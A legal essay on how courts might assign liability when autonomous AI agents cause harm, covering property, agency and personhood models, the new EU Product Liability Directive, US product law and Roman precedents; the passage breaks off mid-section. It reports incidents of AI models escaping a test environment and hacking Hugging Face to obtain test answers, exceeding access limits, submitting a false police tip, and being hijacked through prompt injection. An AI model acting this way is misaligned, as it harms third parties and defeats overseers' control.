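# Legal categories for autonomous AI agents: property, legal agent or limited legal person, and who answers for the harm

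## What is a legal category, and when does an AI agent act unexpectedly?

An AI agent is software that pursues a goal by choosing and carrying out actions itself. It may search the web, write to suppliers, place orders or run programs on other computers, often with no human watching. Sometimes it does something that nobody told it to do, and someone else loses money or data as a result. A court then has to decide who bears the loss, and the decision depends partly on the agent's legal category.

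Lawyers mostly discuss three categories for AI agents. As property, an AI agent is a tool like a lorry, and the people who make, own or use it answer for the damage under the rules that cover tools. A legal agent can act for someone else, the principal, and legally bind them by doing so, as an employee does by signing purchase orders for an employer. Some lawyers would treat AI agents in much the same way. A limited legal person would have some assets and duties of its own, so a victim could claim against the AI agent itself. The European Parliament raised this possibility in a 2017 resolution, under the name "electronic persons".

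### Persons and things

European legal systems inherited the division between persons and things from Roman law. A legal person is any human or organisation that can hold rights, owe duties, own assets and be sued in its own name. A thing can do none of these. Persons own, sell and insure it, and anyone it injures has to find a person to claim against.

The Finnish legal philosopher Visa Kurki argued in *A Theory of Legal Personhood* (2019) that legal personality is closer to a bundle of capacities than to a single status that an entity either has or lacks. These capacities usually come together but need not. Some are passive. A newborn baby can own a house and has a right to bodily safety, although it can do nothing in law for itself. Others are active, such as making contracts or answering for a wrong. A healthy adult has nearly all of these capacities, and a legislature can give an entity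 some and withhold the rest.

Companies have many of the rights and duties of a legal person. They own property, make contracts, sue and pay damages, though they cannot marry. Ships have far fewer. In the admiralty courts of common-law countries, a creditor can bring a claim against the ship itself, and the court can seize and sell it to pay the debt, but the ship cannot own anything or sue anyone. In 2017 New Zealand's parliament made the Whanganui River a legal person, with two human guardians who act in its name, mainly to protect the river and to settle a long dispute with the Māori people who live along it.

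If Kurki is right, we have to ask which capacities an AI agent should have, and for what purpose, rather than simply whether it should be a person. Someone who thinks AI systems might one day deserve protection for their own sake wants a different part of the bundle from someone who wants a fund that victims can claim against. A legislature could let an AI agent hold money and pay damages without taking a position on its moral worth.

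### Kinds of liability

Liability is the duty to make good a loss, usually with money, and it can arise from a contract or a tort. A contract binds those who agreed to it. A buyer owes the price because the buyer promised to pay it, and carelessness is largely irrelevant. Tort law, which French or German lawyers would call delict or non-contractual liability, covers wrongs between people who may never have dealt with each other, such as a driver and the cyclist he knocks down. Contract damages usually aim to put the claimant where they would have been if the promise had been kept, while tort damages usually aim to restore the claimant's position before the wrong.

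In tort law, fault liability requires the victim to prove that the defendant was careless or meant the harm. Under strict liability, the victim only has to prove the injury and its cause. The keeper of a tiger that mauls someone, for example, is liable no matter how good the cage was. Product liability, which falls on the maker or seller of a defective product, is often strict, though the victim must also prove the defect.

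Vicarious liability is liability for a wrong that someone else committed. If a courier injures a cyclist by driving carelessly while making deliveries, his employer pays, even if it trained and supervised him faultlessly. The rule requires a wrongdoer other than the defendant, so it applies awkwardly to software, which cannot commit a legal wrong as long as the law treats it as a thing.

When an AI agent does damage, the developer, the deployer and the user are all possible defendants. The developer builds the model or the AI agent and decides how to train the model. The deployer puts the agent to work in a business or service and typically decides what it can access and how much it can spend. The user gives the agent a task and words the request. The injured third party had no part in the arrangement, controls none of this, and may have no way of finding out where it went wrong.

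### Status, attribution and governance

In *The Phantom Agent*, Gervais and Nay separate three questions that people often treat as one. Status is whether the law treats the system as a person, a thing or something in between. Attribution is whose act it counts as when the system does something. Governance is what precautions, records and supervision the people around the system must maintain, and who enforces them.

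Answering one of these questions does not settle the others. A dog is legally a thing, and in many countries its owner pays if it bites someone. A five-year-old is a person, yet many courts would not hold the child liable for a broken window. A lorry must pass inspection regardless of who would pay after a crash.

Gervais and Nay use the distinction to reject two views, and argue instead that an AI agent has no legal personality but that its conduct still counts as the conduct of an identifiable human principal. The law already binds principals to acts they neither foresaw nor wanted, and it already attributes intentions to companies, which have no minds. Gervais and Nay also propose a test for when a court should treat an AI agent's act as intentional. On their account, attribution achieves every practical result that people hoped to get from personhood. The first view they reject is that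 AI systems have no minds, so every act must trace back to something a human intended. The second is that the systems are budding legal subjects because they behave with some autonomy, and they cite the 2017 resolution as an example.

That argument is persuasive where a principal is easy to identify and the existing rules cover the act. It does not settle what happens when either condition fails.

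### The responsibility gap

The philosopher Andreas Matthias argued in *The Responsibility Gap* (2004) that learning machines would produce cases where nobody can fairly be held responsible. He started from the widely accepted view that it is fair to hold someone responsible for an event only if they knew enough about it and had enough control over it. An operator who follows the manual for an ordinary machine can predict what it will do, and if it does something else, the manufacturer is at fault. A learning machine develops some of its rules of behaviour from experience. No programmer wrote those rules, and programmers may not be able to read them, so neither the manufacturer nor the operator can predict or control the particular act. It would be unjust to blame either of them, and it makes no sense to blame the machine. Matthias concluded that society must either give up such machines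 or face a gap that traditional ideas of responsibility cannot close.

The description fits current AI agents fairly well. Gervais and Nay point out that even the designers cannot see how these systems reach decisions, and that the systems form plans and intermediate goals nobody specified.

This argument has force as a claim about blame but is much weaker as a claim about who pays, because strict and vicarious liability have never required control over the particular act. A tiger's keeper is liable for the harm it does, even though nobody can predict what it will do next. A company may also be unable to predict a specific act by its AI agent and still have every reason to expect something of the kind. Foreseeing the general kind of act is often enough for fault liability.

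### When an AI agent departs from its task

Here, an AI agent's act is unexpected when no human chose it. Such acts vary widely, and incidents that AI companies disclosed in 2026 included several kinds.

Sometimes an AI agent acts unexpectedly because it has its facts wrong. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four hacking tests in which the company's model, Claude, gained unauthorised access to real organisations' systems. The test instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open, so the mistake was at least partly human.

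An AI agent can also misread its instructions, or read them in a way their writer did not intend. On 18 July a small Claude model had the job of "generating and performing example tasks on randomly selected webpages". It came upon a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders and submitted an invented tip about a case. Anthropic had forbidden it to log in, enter personal data, buy anything or submit anything destructive, but the instructions "did not rule out form submissions", according to the company's report as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026). A human tester would presumably have understood without a written rule that a murder inquiry was off limits.

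In other cases, the AI agent exceeds a clear limit. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (9 October 2026) describes the false tip and other cases, including some in which Claude reached data that a website reserved for people who had an access token or had paid a fee. Anthropic calls most of this behaviour "persistence", meaning that when Claude cannot finish a task as given, it works around the obstacle instead of stopping.

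The Hugging Face break-in of July 2026 is the clearest example of an AI agent using unlawful means to reach a permitted goal. Hugging Face hosts AI models and datasets for other developers. OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack, inside a closed environment and with the usual safeguards against hacking switched off. The models got out and, according to OpenAI's (2026) later reconstruction, entered Hugging Face's systems to get the solutions to the test. OpenAI wanted the models to solve the test, but not by breaking into another company. According to *The OpenAI Hack Is Fueling a New Fight Over Open-Source AI* (Perrigo, 2026), they did so without employees' "direction, oversight, or, for several days, even awareness".

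Finally, an outsider may cause the act on purpose. A dishonest seller could hide instructions in a product page for any AI agent reading it to accept a higher price. Security researchers call this prompt injection. In this case there is a human wrongdoer, but the victim may be unable to find them.

These kinds overlap (the break-in at Hugging Face also exceeded a limit), but they matter because different people may be responsible for each. A vague instruction can be traced to whoever wrote it. A limit that was only written in a prompt, with nothing to enforce it, raises questions about the deployer. An agent's use of unlawful means may reveal more about how the developer trained the model.

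### Who answered for the incidents of 2026

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) lists the damage as unauthorised access to a limited set of internal datasets and to several credentials, and reports no evidence of tampering with the models and datasets that the public uses. OpenAI later found that its models had also used four accounts on four other services. OpenAI was the developer, deployer and user in this incident, so the roles were clear.

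OpenAI said openly that its models caused the intrusion at Hugging Face. "We had a significant security incident during evaluation of our models," its chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote in a statement quoted by Fatimah (2026) in *OpenAI says its AI model went rogue and hacked startup*. This acknowledges causal responsibility, but OpenAI takes no position on legal liability in its published account. Hugging Face had gone to the police before it knew who was behind the intrusion. Its chief executive then said he believed there had been "no malicious intent" on OpenAI's part, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. Hugging Face still demanded $100 million from OpenAI, according to The Next Web's *Hugging Face is billing OpenAI $100mn for hacking it*.

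The break-in is a poor example of Matthias's gap. *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) summarises OpenAI's technical report, in which the company acknowledges that it saw models escaping their test environment in late May and let the evaluation run. Nobody at OpenAI picked Hugging Face as a target, but by July the company knew that models could escape.

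On 29 September, a New York non-profit, Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology, sued OpenAI in San Francisco. *OpenAI lawsuit asks court to stop its AI agents hacking again* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the group wants an order barring OpenAI, and the AI agents it builds, from entering computer systems without authorisation. The group is not asking for damages, and Hugging Face is not a party. The complaint attributes the agents' conduct to OpenAI in a single line, "OpenAI is responsible for the conduct of its agents", and cites a California statute, AB 316, which bars defendants from pleading that their AI caused the harm on its own. OpenAI calls the suit "completely without merit".

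The harm in Anthropic's October cases was smaller. Anthropic described the real-world impact as minimal, and the Philadelphia police confirmed that their website had marked the false tip as spam and never forwarded it. The police learned of the tip only when Anthropic told them in October, and they called the delay unacceptable. Anthropic notified the government agencies involved and briefed the White House. Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that the company also said it was changing its training to make such behaviour less likely.

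The European Commission's AI Office, which has had the power to enforce the EU's AI Act since 2 August 2026, sent information requests to OpenAI and Anthropic about the break-ins disclosed over the summer. It had found the documents that the companies volunteered insufficient, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026). In early December the Commission was preparing formal investigations, which could open that month or slip to January. Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, quotes a spokesperson as saying that the Commission had so far "only sent requests for information" and was assessing the replies. A breach of the Act can cost a company up to 3% of its yearly sales. But the Act exempts research, and legal experts doubt that it covers incidents during testing. Even a successful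 case would end in a fine, which would not compensate victims.

### The purchasing case

In all these incidents, the company that built the model was also running it. In commercial use, different companies often build and run the model, as in the following invented example, the purchasing case.

A wholesaler deploys an AI agent to buy stock and tells it to spend at most €10,000. The agent runs on a model that another company developed. It orders €60,000 worth of goods from a supplier.

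Later, while looking for prices, the same AI agent enters a web shop's computer systems without permission and destroys records. The shop loses €300,000. One of the shop's private customers spends €2,000 restoring personal files.

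## Who pays if the AI agent is treated as property?

If the AI agent in the purchasing case is property, it cannot owe money, so everyone who lost money has to claim against a person or company behind it, usually its maker or its deployer. The maker faces product liability, while the deployer mostly faces ordinary negligence law, although some lawyers would make the deployer strictly liable, like the keeper of a dangerous animal.

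### The maker under the new EU Directive

European law has made manufacturers strictly liable for defective products since 1985. The drafters had physical goods in mind, and lawyers argued for decades about whether software counted. The European Union's *Liability for defective products* (2024), the new Product Liability Directive (2024/2853), replaces the old rules for products that reach the market after 8 December 2026. It settles the question by treating software as a product, whether it runs on the buyer's computer or the supplier's servers, and its preamble mentions AI systems by name.

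A manufacturer is anyone who develops a product, has it made, or puts their own name on it. This includes a company that sells an AI agent under its own brand (ActuIA, *Agents IA*, 2026). The model inside the agent is a component, and its developer is also liable if the model is defective. The victim can then claim the whole sum from either company and leave them to divide it. If the manufacturer is outside the EU, as the largest AI developers are, the victim can also claim against the importer or the manufacturer's authorised representative. Free and open-source software is exempt when nobody supplies it commercially, but a company that builds such software into a commercial product is liable for the software's defects.

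A product is defective if it lacks the safety that the law requires or that the public can rightly expect. Courts must consider all the circumstances, including foreseeable misuse and any ability the product has to keep learning after it is sold. A warning is not enough to make an unsafe product safe. According to the preamble, a manufacturer that designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour "should remain liable for behaviour that causes harm". This comes close to answering Matthias directly, because a developer cannot escape liability by showing that nobody could have predicted the particular act.

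The victim still has to show a defect, and an unexpected act is not automatically one. The article only lists the ability to learn among the things a court must weigh. Nobody yet knows how much safety the public can expect from an AI agent. A court might compare it with a careful human buyer or with other AI agents on the market, and the results could differ a lot, because an agent may make fewer mistakes than a person but much stranger ones. The existence of a newer model that behaves better does not by itself make the older one defective.

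### Control after the sale

Under the 1985 rules, a manufacturer could avoid liability by showing that the defect probably arose after the product left its hands. That made sense for a product like a ladder, which the manufacturer no longer controls once it is sold. But an AI agent usually runs on servers that the developer can change at any time. Under the new Directive, a product stays within the manufacturer's control as long as the manufacturer can supply updates.

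A manufacturer cannot use the defence that the defect arose after the product was put on the market if the defect comes from software within its control, from an update, or from the lack of an update needed for safety. The Directive does not oblige anyone to issue updates, but a manufacturer that leaves a known flaw unfixed may have to pay for the resulting harm. It is not liable on this ground if the owner failed to install an available update.

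An update or an AI system's continuous learning can make a product legally new if the change goes beyond the original risk assessment and increases the danger. The ten-year period within which victims can sue then starts again. Anyone who makes such a change outside the original manufacturer's control, and then supplies the product or puts it into service, also counts as a manufacturer. A deployer that retrains a model extensively could therefore take on a developer's liability without meaning to.

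### Proving the defect

The claimant has to prove the defect, the damage and the causal link between them. The Directive gives claimants some help with this, because an outsider would rarely manage it alone against an AI developer.

A claimant who presents enough facts to make the claim plausible can ask the court to order the defendant to disclose relevant evidence. For an AI agent, this might include its activity logs, its instructions and the results of safety tests. The court can require the defendant to present the evidence in a form that people can understand, and it can protect trade secrets. If the defendant fails to disclose the evidence, the court presumes that the product was defective.

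The court must also presume a defect if the product did not meet a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of damage, or if it obviously malfunctioned in ordinary use. The preamble gives the example of a glass bottle that explodes. Once the defect is established, the court presumes that it caused the damage if such defects typically cause damage of that kind.

For AI, the most important presumption is probably the one for complex cases. If claimants have seen the evidence and still face "excessive difficulties" in proving the defect or the causal link, they need only show that what they cannot prove is likely. The preamble gives machine learning as an example of such complexity and does not require claimants to explain how an AI system's characteristics make their case hard to prove. The defendant can rebut any of these presumptions.

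How much this helps will depend on what judges consider excessive. Faegre Drinker's *Transposing the EU's New Product Liability Directive* reports that a business group has asked the European Commission for guidance on the presumptions. The Finnish and Swedish bills use less demanding wording than the Directive, a difference that may conflict with its ban on stricter or looser national rules.

### The remaining defences

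A manufacturer can avoid liability by proving that it never placed the product on the market or put it into service, which could protect a developer whose model causes damage during internal testing. The manufacturer also has a defence if the defect resulted from complying with the law. The maker of a component, such as a model, can argue that the fault lay in the design of the product around it. If someone sells a purchasing agent with unlimited access to a company's accounts, the model's developer might well succeed with that argument.

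The development risk defence is more controversial. It applies if nobody could have discovered the defect with the most advanced scientific and technical knowledge available while the manufacturer controlled the product. What the particular company knew does not matter. The defence looks weak for AI agents that exceed their limits, because developers themselves published examples throughout 2026. It might still work for a kind of failure that nobody had seen before. States can also remove the defence in some cases. Finland has long excluded it, while Germany keeps it with an exception for genetically engineered products.

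A manufacturer cannot reduce its liability by pointing to a third party who contributed to the damage. If an AI agent is defective because it is too easy to hijack, and a dishonest seller uses prompt injection to take it over, the manufacturer owes the victim the full amount. The manufacturer also cannot limit its liability to victims by contract, but it may owe less if the victim was careless.

### Who may claim, and for what

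Only natural persons (human beings) have a right to compensation under the Directive. An insurer or another company can claim only by taking over an injured person's rights or acting on that person's behalf.

The Directive covers death and injury, including medically recognised psychological harm, as well as damage to property and the destruction or corruption of data. It excludes property used only for work, so a self-employed designer can claim for a ruined work laptop if she also uses it at home. She cannot claim for the loss of a file she uses for work, even if she also uses it privately. The rule for data is stricter in order to avoid an excessive number of lawsuits.

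The Directive can allow a claim for destroyed data but not for leaked data, though data protection law may allow a claim for a leak. Hugging Face could not have used the new rules after the break-in of July 2026, because it is a company and had reported unauthorised access, not destroyed data.

The Directive also excludes pure economic loss, which is financial loss that does not follow from injury to the claimant or damage to the claimant's property. It covers wages that someone loses after an accident, but not money that an AI agent wastes on a bad purchase. Pure economic loss is the most likely kind of damage from AI agents that mainly buy, book and pay. According to ActuIA, JPMorgan Chase warned on 13 October 2026 that customers who give an AI agent their login details will bear the resulting losses themselves. The Directive would not help those customers claim against the agent's manufacturer.

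### Which countries are ready

Each member state must write the Directive into its own law by 9 December 2026. Until it does, victims there cannot rely on the Directive directly against a private company, although courts must interpret existing law in line with it as far as possible.

Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) found that, less than four months before the deadline, only three of the 27 EU member states had finished writing the directive into national law.

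| Stage in Reed Smith's survey | Member states |
|---|---|
| Law adopted | Croatia, Hungary, Lithuania |
| Draft law prepared | Belgium, Cyprus, Czech Republic, Denmark, Finland, Germany, Italy, Netherlands, Poland, Slovakia, Slovenia, Sweden |
| First steps, no published draft | Austria, Bulgaria, Estonia, France, Ireland, Latvia, Romania |
| No known public progress | Greece, Luxembourg, Malta, Portugal, Spain |

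Germany's parliament passed the law on 8 October, and the official gazette published it on 27 October, according to Januschewsky (2026) in *Neue Produkthaftung*. An Austrian ministry published a draft in late October, but the government had still not sent a bill to parliament by 4 December, so Austria will almost certainly be late. Even in Germany, the courts have yet to work out when a software error entitles someone to damages, as Nicolas (2026) points out in *Neues Produkthaftungsrecht*.

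Products on the market before 9 December 2026 stay under the 1985 rules, which left it unclear whether software counts as a product. An AI agent released in November 2026 would come under the new Directive only if a later change was large enough to make it a new product.

### American courts and AI as a product

The United States has no general federal product liability law. Each state has its own rules, mostly made by courts. Courts used to hesitate to apply these rules to software, as Morrison Foerster's *Software Gains New Status as a Product Under Strict Liability Law* recounts. In 2020, for example, a federal appeals court held that an algorithm New Jersey judges used to assess defendants before trial was not a product. Whether software counts as a product matters because a well-developed and often harsh body of law applies to products, as George Mason University's *Interactive AI Chatbot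 Liability* (2026) explains. A claimant who sues over a service usually has to prove carelessness.

The leading case on AI is *Garcia v. Character Technologies*. A mother sued the company behind Character.AI, an app for talking to invented characters, after her 14-year-old son killed himself. She argued that the app's design was defective. The company replied that software is not a tangible good and so cannot be a product. On 21 May 2025, the U.S. District Court for the Middle District of Florida let most of the case go ahead. According to Winston & Strawn's *Is an AI Chatbot a Product?*, the court held that the app is a product insofar as the defect lies in its design rather than in the ideas or expressions within it.

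The distinction between design and ideas predates AI. In 1991 a federal appeals court rejected a product liability claim from two people who ate poisonous mushrooms after relying on an encyclopaedia. The court reasoned that a book is a product but the ideas in it are not. Chatbots are hard to classify this way because they cause harm through words. An AI agent that deletes files or sends payments should be easier to classify, since the harm does not depend on anyone reading or believing what it writes.

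The claim against Google, which had supplied technology to Character Technologies, also survived. The judge found that Google's alleged involvement supported the theory that it "substantially participated in integrating its models" into the app, according to Law360's *Google, Character.AI Can't Escape Suit Over Teen's Suicide*. The finding could matter to developers whose models run inside other companies' AI agents. Google strongly disagreed with the ruling and said it had not created, designed or managed the app.

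*Garcia* is a weak precedent, though. A single trial court decided it, at a stage when the court had to assume that the mother's allegations were true. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, so no jury decided whether the app was defective and no appeal court reviewed the reasoning.

In February 2026 a California court grouped twelve product liability cases against OpenAI to be handled together, the National Law Review reports. The claimants allege that ChatGPT reinforced delusions and encouraged suicidal thoughts. In April a federal judge refused to pause another suit, over a man who killed his mother and then himself (Daily Journal, *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted*, 2026). Both rulings were procedural, and neither decided whether ChatGPT is a product.

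### Design defects and purely financial loss

When every copy of an AI agent has the same flaw, an American claimant would normally call it a design defect. Courts use two main tests, and some states combine them. Under the first, a design is defective if the product was less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect. *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026) reports that the plaintiffs in *Raine*, one of the suits against OpenAI, rely on this test. Under the second, courts weigh the design's risks against its benefits and often require the claimant to show that a reasonable alternative design would have prevented the harm.

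The second test could work well for AI agents. Someone who loses money because an agent ignored its spending limit could argue that the maker should have put the limit in the payment software, where the model cannot override it. An alternative design for the model itself is harder to describe, because nobody knows exactly which change in training would have stopped the model from breaking into a computer system, or what else that change would have affected.

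In the United States, unlike in the EU, companies can also bring product liability claims for damage to their property, but the economic loss rule limits their tort claims. In *East River Steamship v. Transamerica Delaval* (1986), the Supreme Court held that a commercial buyer cannot sue in tort when a defective product damages only itself. The buyer has to rely on the contract, where the parties could have dealt with the risk and set the price accordingly. The case arose under maritime law, but most states have a similar rule.

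A related rule stops strangers from suing over purely financial losses. In 2019 California's Supreme Court rejected negligence claims from businesses that had suffered no injury or property damage but had lost customers when a huge gas leak emptied the surrounding neighbourhood. The judges worried that liability would have no clear limit, since almost any accident costs somebody money. An AI agent that disrupts one supplier could likewise cost hundreds of that supplier's customers money.

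Data deletion is hard to classify as either property damage or financial loss. American courts have disagreed, mainly in insurance disputes, about whether data is tangible property that someone can physically damage.

### A careless deployer

A deployer is liable for its own carelessness, whether or not it should also answer for an AI agent as it would for an employee. The claimant has to prove that the deployer took less care than a reasonable business would have, and that this caused a loss the law protects against.

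A business can be careless in choosing an AI agent, for example by using a shopping assistant to manage payroll or by ignoring a developer's published warnings. More often, it will probably be careless in configuring the agent. For example, it might only tell the agent to spend at most €10,000, which is easy but unreliable, instead of giving it a bank card with that limit, which works whatever the agent does. A business can also fail to supervise the agent, by not reading its logs or by having nobody available to stop it.

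The American judge Learned Hand put the idea of reasonable care into a formula in *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947). Leaving out a precaution is negligent if

B < P × L

where B is the burden of the precaution, P the probability of the harm without it, and L the size of the loss. Suppose a hard spending limit costs €200 to set up, and that without it there is a 2% chance that the agent overspends by €50,000. The expected loss is €1,000, so a business that saves the €200 is negligent. Judges rarely do the sum, but many of them reason along these lines.

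The formula gives a clear result when a business can estimate the risk. It is less useful for an agent that breaks into a stranger's computer system, because the deployer may have no idea how likely that is. The burden of precaution can also be high. Having a person approve every step would prevent most accidents, but it would remove most of the reason for using an AI agent. A deployer may therefore take every reasonable precaution and still cause a large loss, and under fault liability the victim gets nothing from the deployer.

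Victims also have trouble proving their claims, because the deployer, not the victim, has the logs. The Product Liability Directive's rules on disclosure and presumptions do not apply to ordinary negligence claims. The Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive to make such claims easier, but withdrew it. In *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*, Jahangir (2026) and a member of the European Parliament discuss the gaps this left.

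### Dangerous activities and dangerous things

Under strict liability, the victim would not have to prove carelessness. American courts impose it for abnormally dangerous activities, such as blasting with explosives. According to the *Restatement (Third) of Torts*, an influential summary of American law, the activity must create a highly significant risk of physical harm even when everyone takes reasonable care, and it must not be in common use. Buying stock with an AI agent meets neither condition, and the second becomes harder to meet as more businesses use such agents.

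Italian law is more flexible. Anyone who causes harm through a dangerous activity must pay unless they prove they took every suitable measure to avoid it. A court could apply this to an AI agent with wide access to other people's systems, though it would first have to decide that using one is a dangerous activity.

France goes furthest, making the keeper of a thing strictly liable for the damage it does. The keeper is whoever has the use, direction and control of the thing. Since a 1956 case about exploding oxygen cylinders, French courts have sometimes distinguished between control of a thing's structure, which may stay with the maker, and control of its behaviour, which passes to the user. This distinction seems to fit AI agents well, because the developer trains the model and the deployer decides what it can do. But lawyers disagree about whether software is a "thing" under this rule,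 and a 2017 government draft would have limited the rule to tangible things.

### The animal analogy

Animals are property that acts on its own, so they are a natural comparison for AI agents. In *Liability in Robotics* (2010), the computer scientist Richard Kelley and colleagues proposed treating some robots like domesticated animals.

The traditional common-law rule is milder for domesticated animals than for tigers. The keeper of a dog or a horse is strictly liable only if he knew that this particular animal had a dangerous tendency and if that tendency caused the injury. Someone who knows that his dog bites is liable when it bites the postman, however carefully he tied it up. If he had no reason to suspect that the dog would bite, the postman has to prove negligence. Many American states have since passed stricter laws for dogs.

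Applied to AI agents, the rule makes liability depend on what the deployer knew. When OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, the company already knew that they could escape, which is rather like knowing that the dog bites. A wholesaler that had never seen its purchasing agent misbehave would have a stronger defence.

The comparison with dogs is harder to apply when an AI agent has many copies. One dog's bite reveals nothing about the neighbour's dog, but thousands of businesses may be running the same model. If one copy breaks into a computer system and the developer publishes a report, arguably every deployer now knows about the tendency. Liability then depends largely on how broadly a court describes that tendency. It is common knowledge that AI agents sometimes exceed their limits, so that description would make almost every deployer strictly liable, whereas hardly anyone could have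 known that this particular model breaks into web shops when comparing prices.

Under German law, the keeper of a pet is strictly liable for the harm it does, but the keeper of an animal that serves a business, such as a farmer's cow, can avoid liability by proving that he took proper care. By analogy, a company with an AI agent would be liable unless it proved that it had taken proper care, so the victim would at least not have to obtain the evidence.

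Animal law also gives little guidance on the developer's liability. People don't normally sue the breeder when a dog bites, since the breeder has no control over the dog after selling it. An AI developer, by contrast, can quickly change the behaviour of every copy. The animal analogy fits the deployer reasonably well, but a court would need product liability law to hold the developer responsible.

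### Noxal liability and the peculium

Roman law dealt with a harder version of the problem. Slaves were property, but they ran shops, commanded ships and managed their owners' money. They also stole and injured people. The Romans had separate rules for the wrongs slaves committed and the debts they ran up.

If a slave committed a wrong, the victim could bring a noxal action against the owner, who could pay the damages or hand over the slave. The jurist Gaius explained in the second century that it would be unfair for a slave's wickedness to cost the owner more than the slave was worth. Liability passed to the buyer if the slave was sold. An owner who knew about the wrong and could have prevented it lost the choice and had to pay in full. A similar rule applied to animals.

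A Roman slave owner could let a slave manage a fund called the peculium, which still legally belonged to the owner. If the slave failed to pay a supplier, the supplier could sue the owner, but only for up to the value of the fund, plus anything the owner had gained from the deal. The owner could first deduct from the fund what the slave owed him. The cap did not apply if the owner had authorised the transaction or had put the slave in charge of the business.

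Both rules let people profit from someone else's activity without risking everything they owned. The Italian legal philosopher Ugo Pagallo drew on this in *The Laws of Robots* (2013) to suggest a "digital peculium" for artificial agents that trade. A business would set money aside for its AI agent, and those who dealt with the agent would know how much they could recover. The agent would not have to be a legal person, since a slave was not one either. But proposals to give an AI person its own funds descend from this idea.

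Where the Roman rules cap the owner's liability, the claimant bears the rest of the loss. If the wholesaler had given its AI agent a peculium of €10,000, the supplier could recover €10,000 plus whatever the wholesaler gained from the goods. Under noxal liability, the wholesaler could answer the web shop's claim for €300,000 by handing over the AI agent. A slave's labour was valuable to the victim, who could use or sell it, but a copy of a program that the wholesaler rents by the month is worth almost nothing to the shop. The wholesaler could also start another copy after handing the first one over.

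Critics also object on moral grounds to using slavery as a neutral model for managing risk, because slaves were human beings whom the law treated as things. The computer scientist Joanna Bryson, who believes that robots should remain tools that people own, titled a 2010 paper *Robots Should Be Slaves* and later regretted the word "slaves" because of its human history. Comparing AI agents to slaves may also suggest that they are already persons whom the law wrongly oppresses, which is the opposite of what most people who make the comparison intend.

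Slaves also had a different legal status from AI agents, because Roman law recognised that a slave could commit a wrong, understand a promise and respond to punishment or the hope of freedom. Many slaves could hope to buy their freedom out of the peculium, which gave them a reason to manage it well. Nobody has shown that a similar fund would influence an AI agent in the same way, so any incentive to be careful has to come from the risk to its owner or developer.

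### California's AB 316

A company might try to avoid all these rules by arguing that the AI agent acted on its own. California has barred that argument since 1 January 2026. Its statute AB 316, which the complaint against OpenAI cites, applies to any defendant who developed, modified or used the AI system.

None of these defendants is automatically liable. The claimant still has to prove negligence, a defective product or some other ground for the claim. The defendants can blame each other, present evidence about causation and foreseeability, and use any other defence the law allows.

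AB 316 bars a deployer from pleading that its AI agent decided by itself to break into a shop's systems, but the defence of foreseeability may bring back part of that argument. The deployer can still plead, on much the same facts, that no reasonable business would have expected a purchasing agent to do so. Because of AB 316, the court then has to examine what the deployer knew and which precautions it took, but the law does not determine the outcome.

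### The purchasing case, loss by loss

Contract law determines whether the wholesaler owes the supplier €60,000. If the wholesaler must pay, it will want to recover the €50,000 above its limit, or at least whatever it cannot get back by reselling the goods. The Directive does not cover this claim, because the wholesaler is a company and the loss is purely financial. In the United States, the economic loss rule would probably defeat a tort claim against the maker. The wholesaler could still claim under its contract with the AI agent's vendor, but software vendors commonly limit their liability in such contracts.

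The web shop, which lost €300,000, cannot claim under the Directive either, however defective the AI agent was. It is a company, and the Directive gives only human beings a right to compensation. The claim would fail even if the owner ran the shop as a sole trader, because the destroyed records were business data.

The shop therefore has to use national law, and its best argument is probably that the wholesaler was careless. It would ask why a purchasing agent could do anything on other companies' websites beyond reading pages and placing orders, and whether anyone was monitoring the agent. It could also sue the developer for negligence, especially if earlier tests had shown similar behaviour. If the shop had no backups, a court might reduce the damages.

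The outcome also depends on the type of loss. German courts have treated the deletion of data as damage to the hard drive that held it, which helps a shop with its own servers more than one that rents space from a cloud provider. French law is more generous, since anyone who causes a loss through fault must in principle compensate for it, even if the loss is purely financial. In California, companies can bring product liability claims for damaged property, so the shop could also try that route. It would have to persuade the court that its records are property and that the AI agent is a product. AB 316 would stop both defendants from arguing in their defence that the AI agent caused the harm autonomously. If neither defendant was careless and no strict liability rule applies, the shop bears the €300,000 loss itself.

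The customer who spent €2,000 on restoring personal files is in the strongest position. He is a natural person, the files were private, and the Directive covers the cost of restoring them. If the AI agent reached the market after 8 December 2026 and his country has adopted the new rules, he can claim against its manufacturer without proving carelessness, whether or not he bought or used the agent. An agent that destroys a shop's records while looking for prices may well count as an obvious malfunction, in which case the court would presume that the agent was defective.

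The manufacturer might be the company that sold the agent, with the model's developer liable as well if the model was defective. It might also be the wholesaler, because the Directive's definition includes businesses that develop a product for their own use. If the wholesaler built the agent from a model it bought and then put the agent to work, the customer could hold the wholesaler strictly liable for the €2,000, while the web shop would still have to prove that the wholesaler was careless.

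Few people would go to court over €2,000, and the customer may prefer to ask the shop for the money. If the shop pays him and takes over his rights, it can bring his claim against the manufacturer and could recover the €2,000 under the Directive, but still none of its own €300,000.

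## Is a business bound by what its AI agent says and signs?

In the purchasing case, the supplier holds an order for €60,000. If that order counts as the wholesaler's, the wholesaler owes the price, and the supplier does not have to prove that anyone was careless or that the AI agent was defective. If a human buyer had placed the order, a court would apply agency law, which determines when one person's promises bind another. AI agents fit agency law badly, but courts and legislatures have mostly reached the same result by other means.

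### Authority and ratification

A legal agent needs authority to bind the principal. Actual authority comes from the principal's instructions, such as a café owner's request that her assistant order twenty chairs. It includes implied authority, which covers whatever the agent can reasonably understand the job to require. *AI Agents and the Law* (Riedl and Desai, 2025) gives the example of an agent told to send a document by overnight mail, who may choose the courier.

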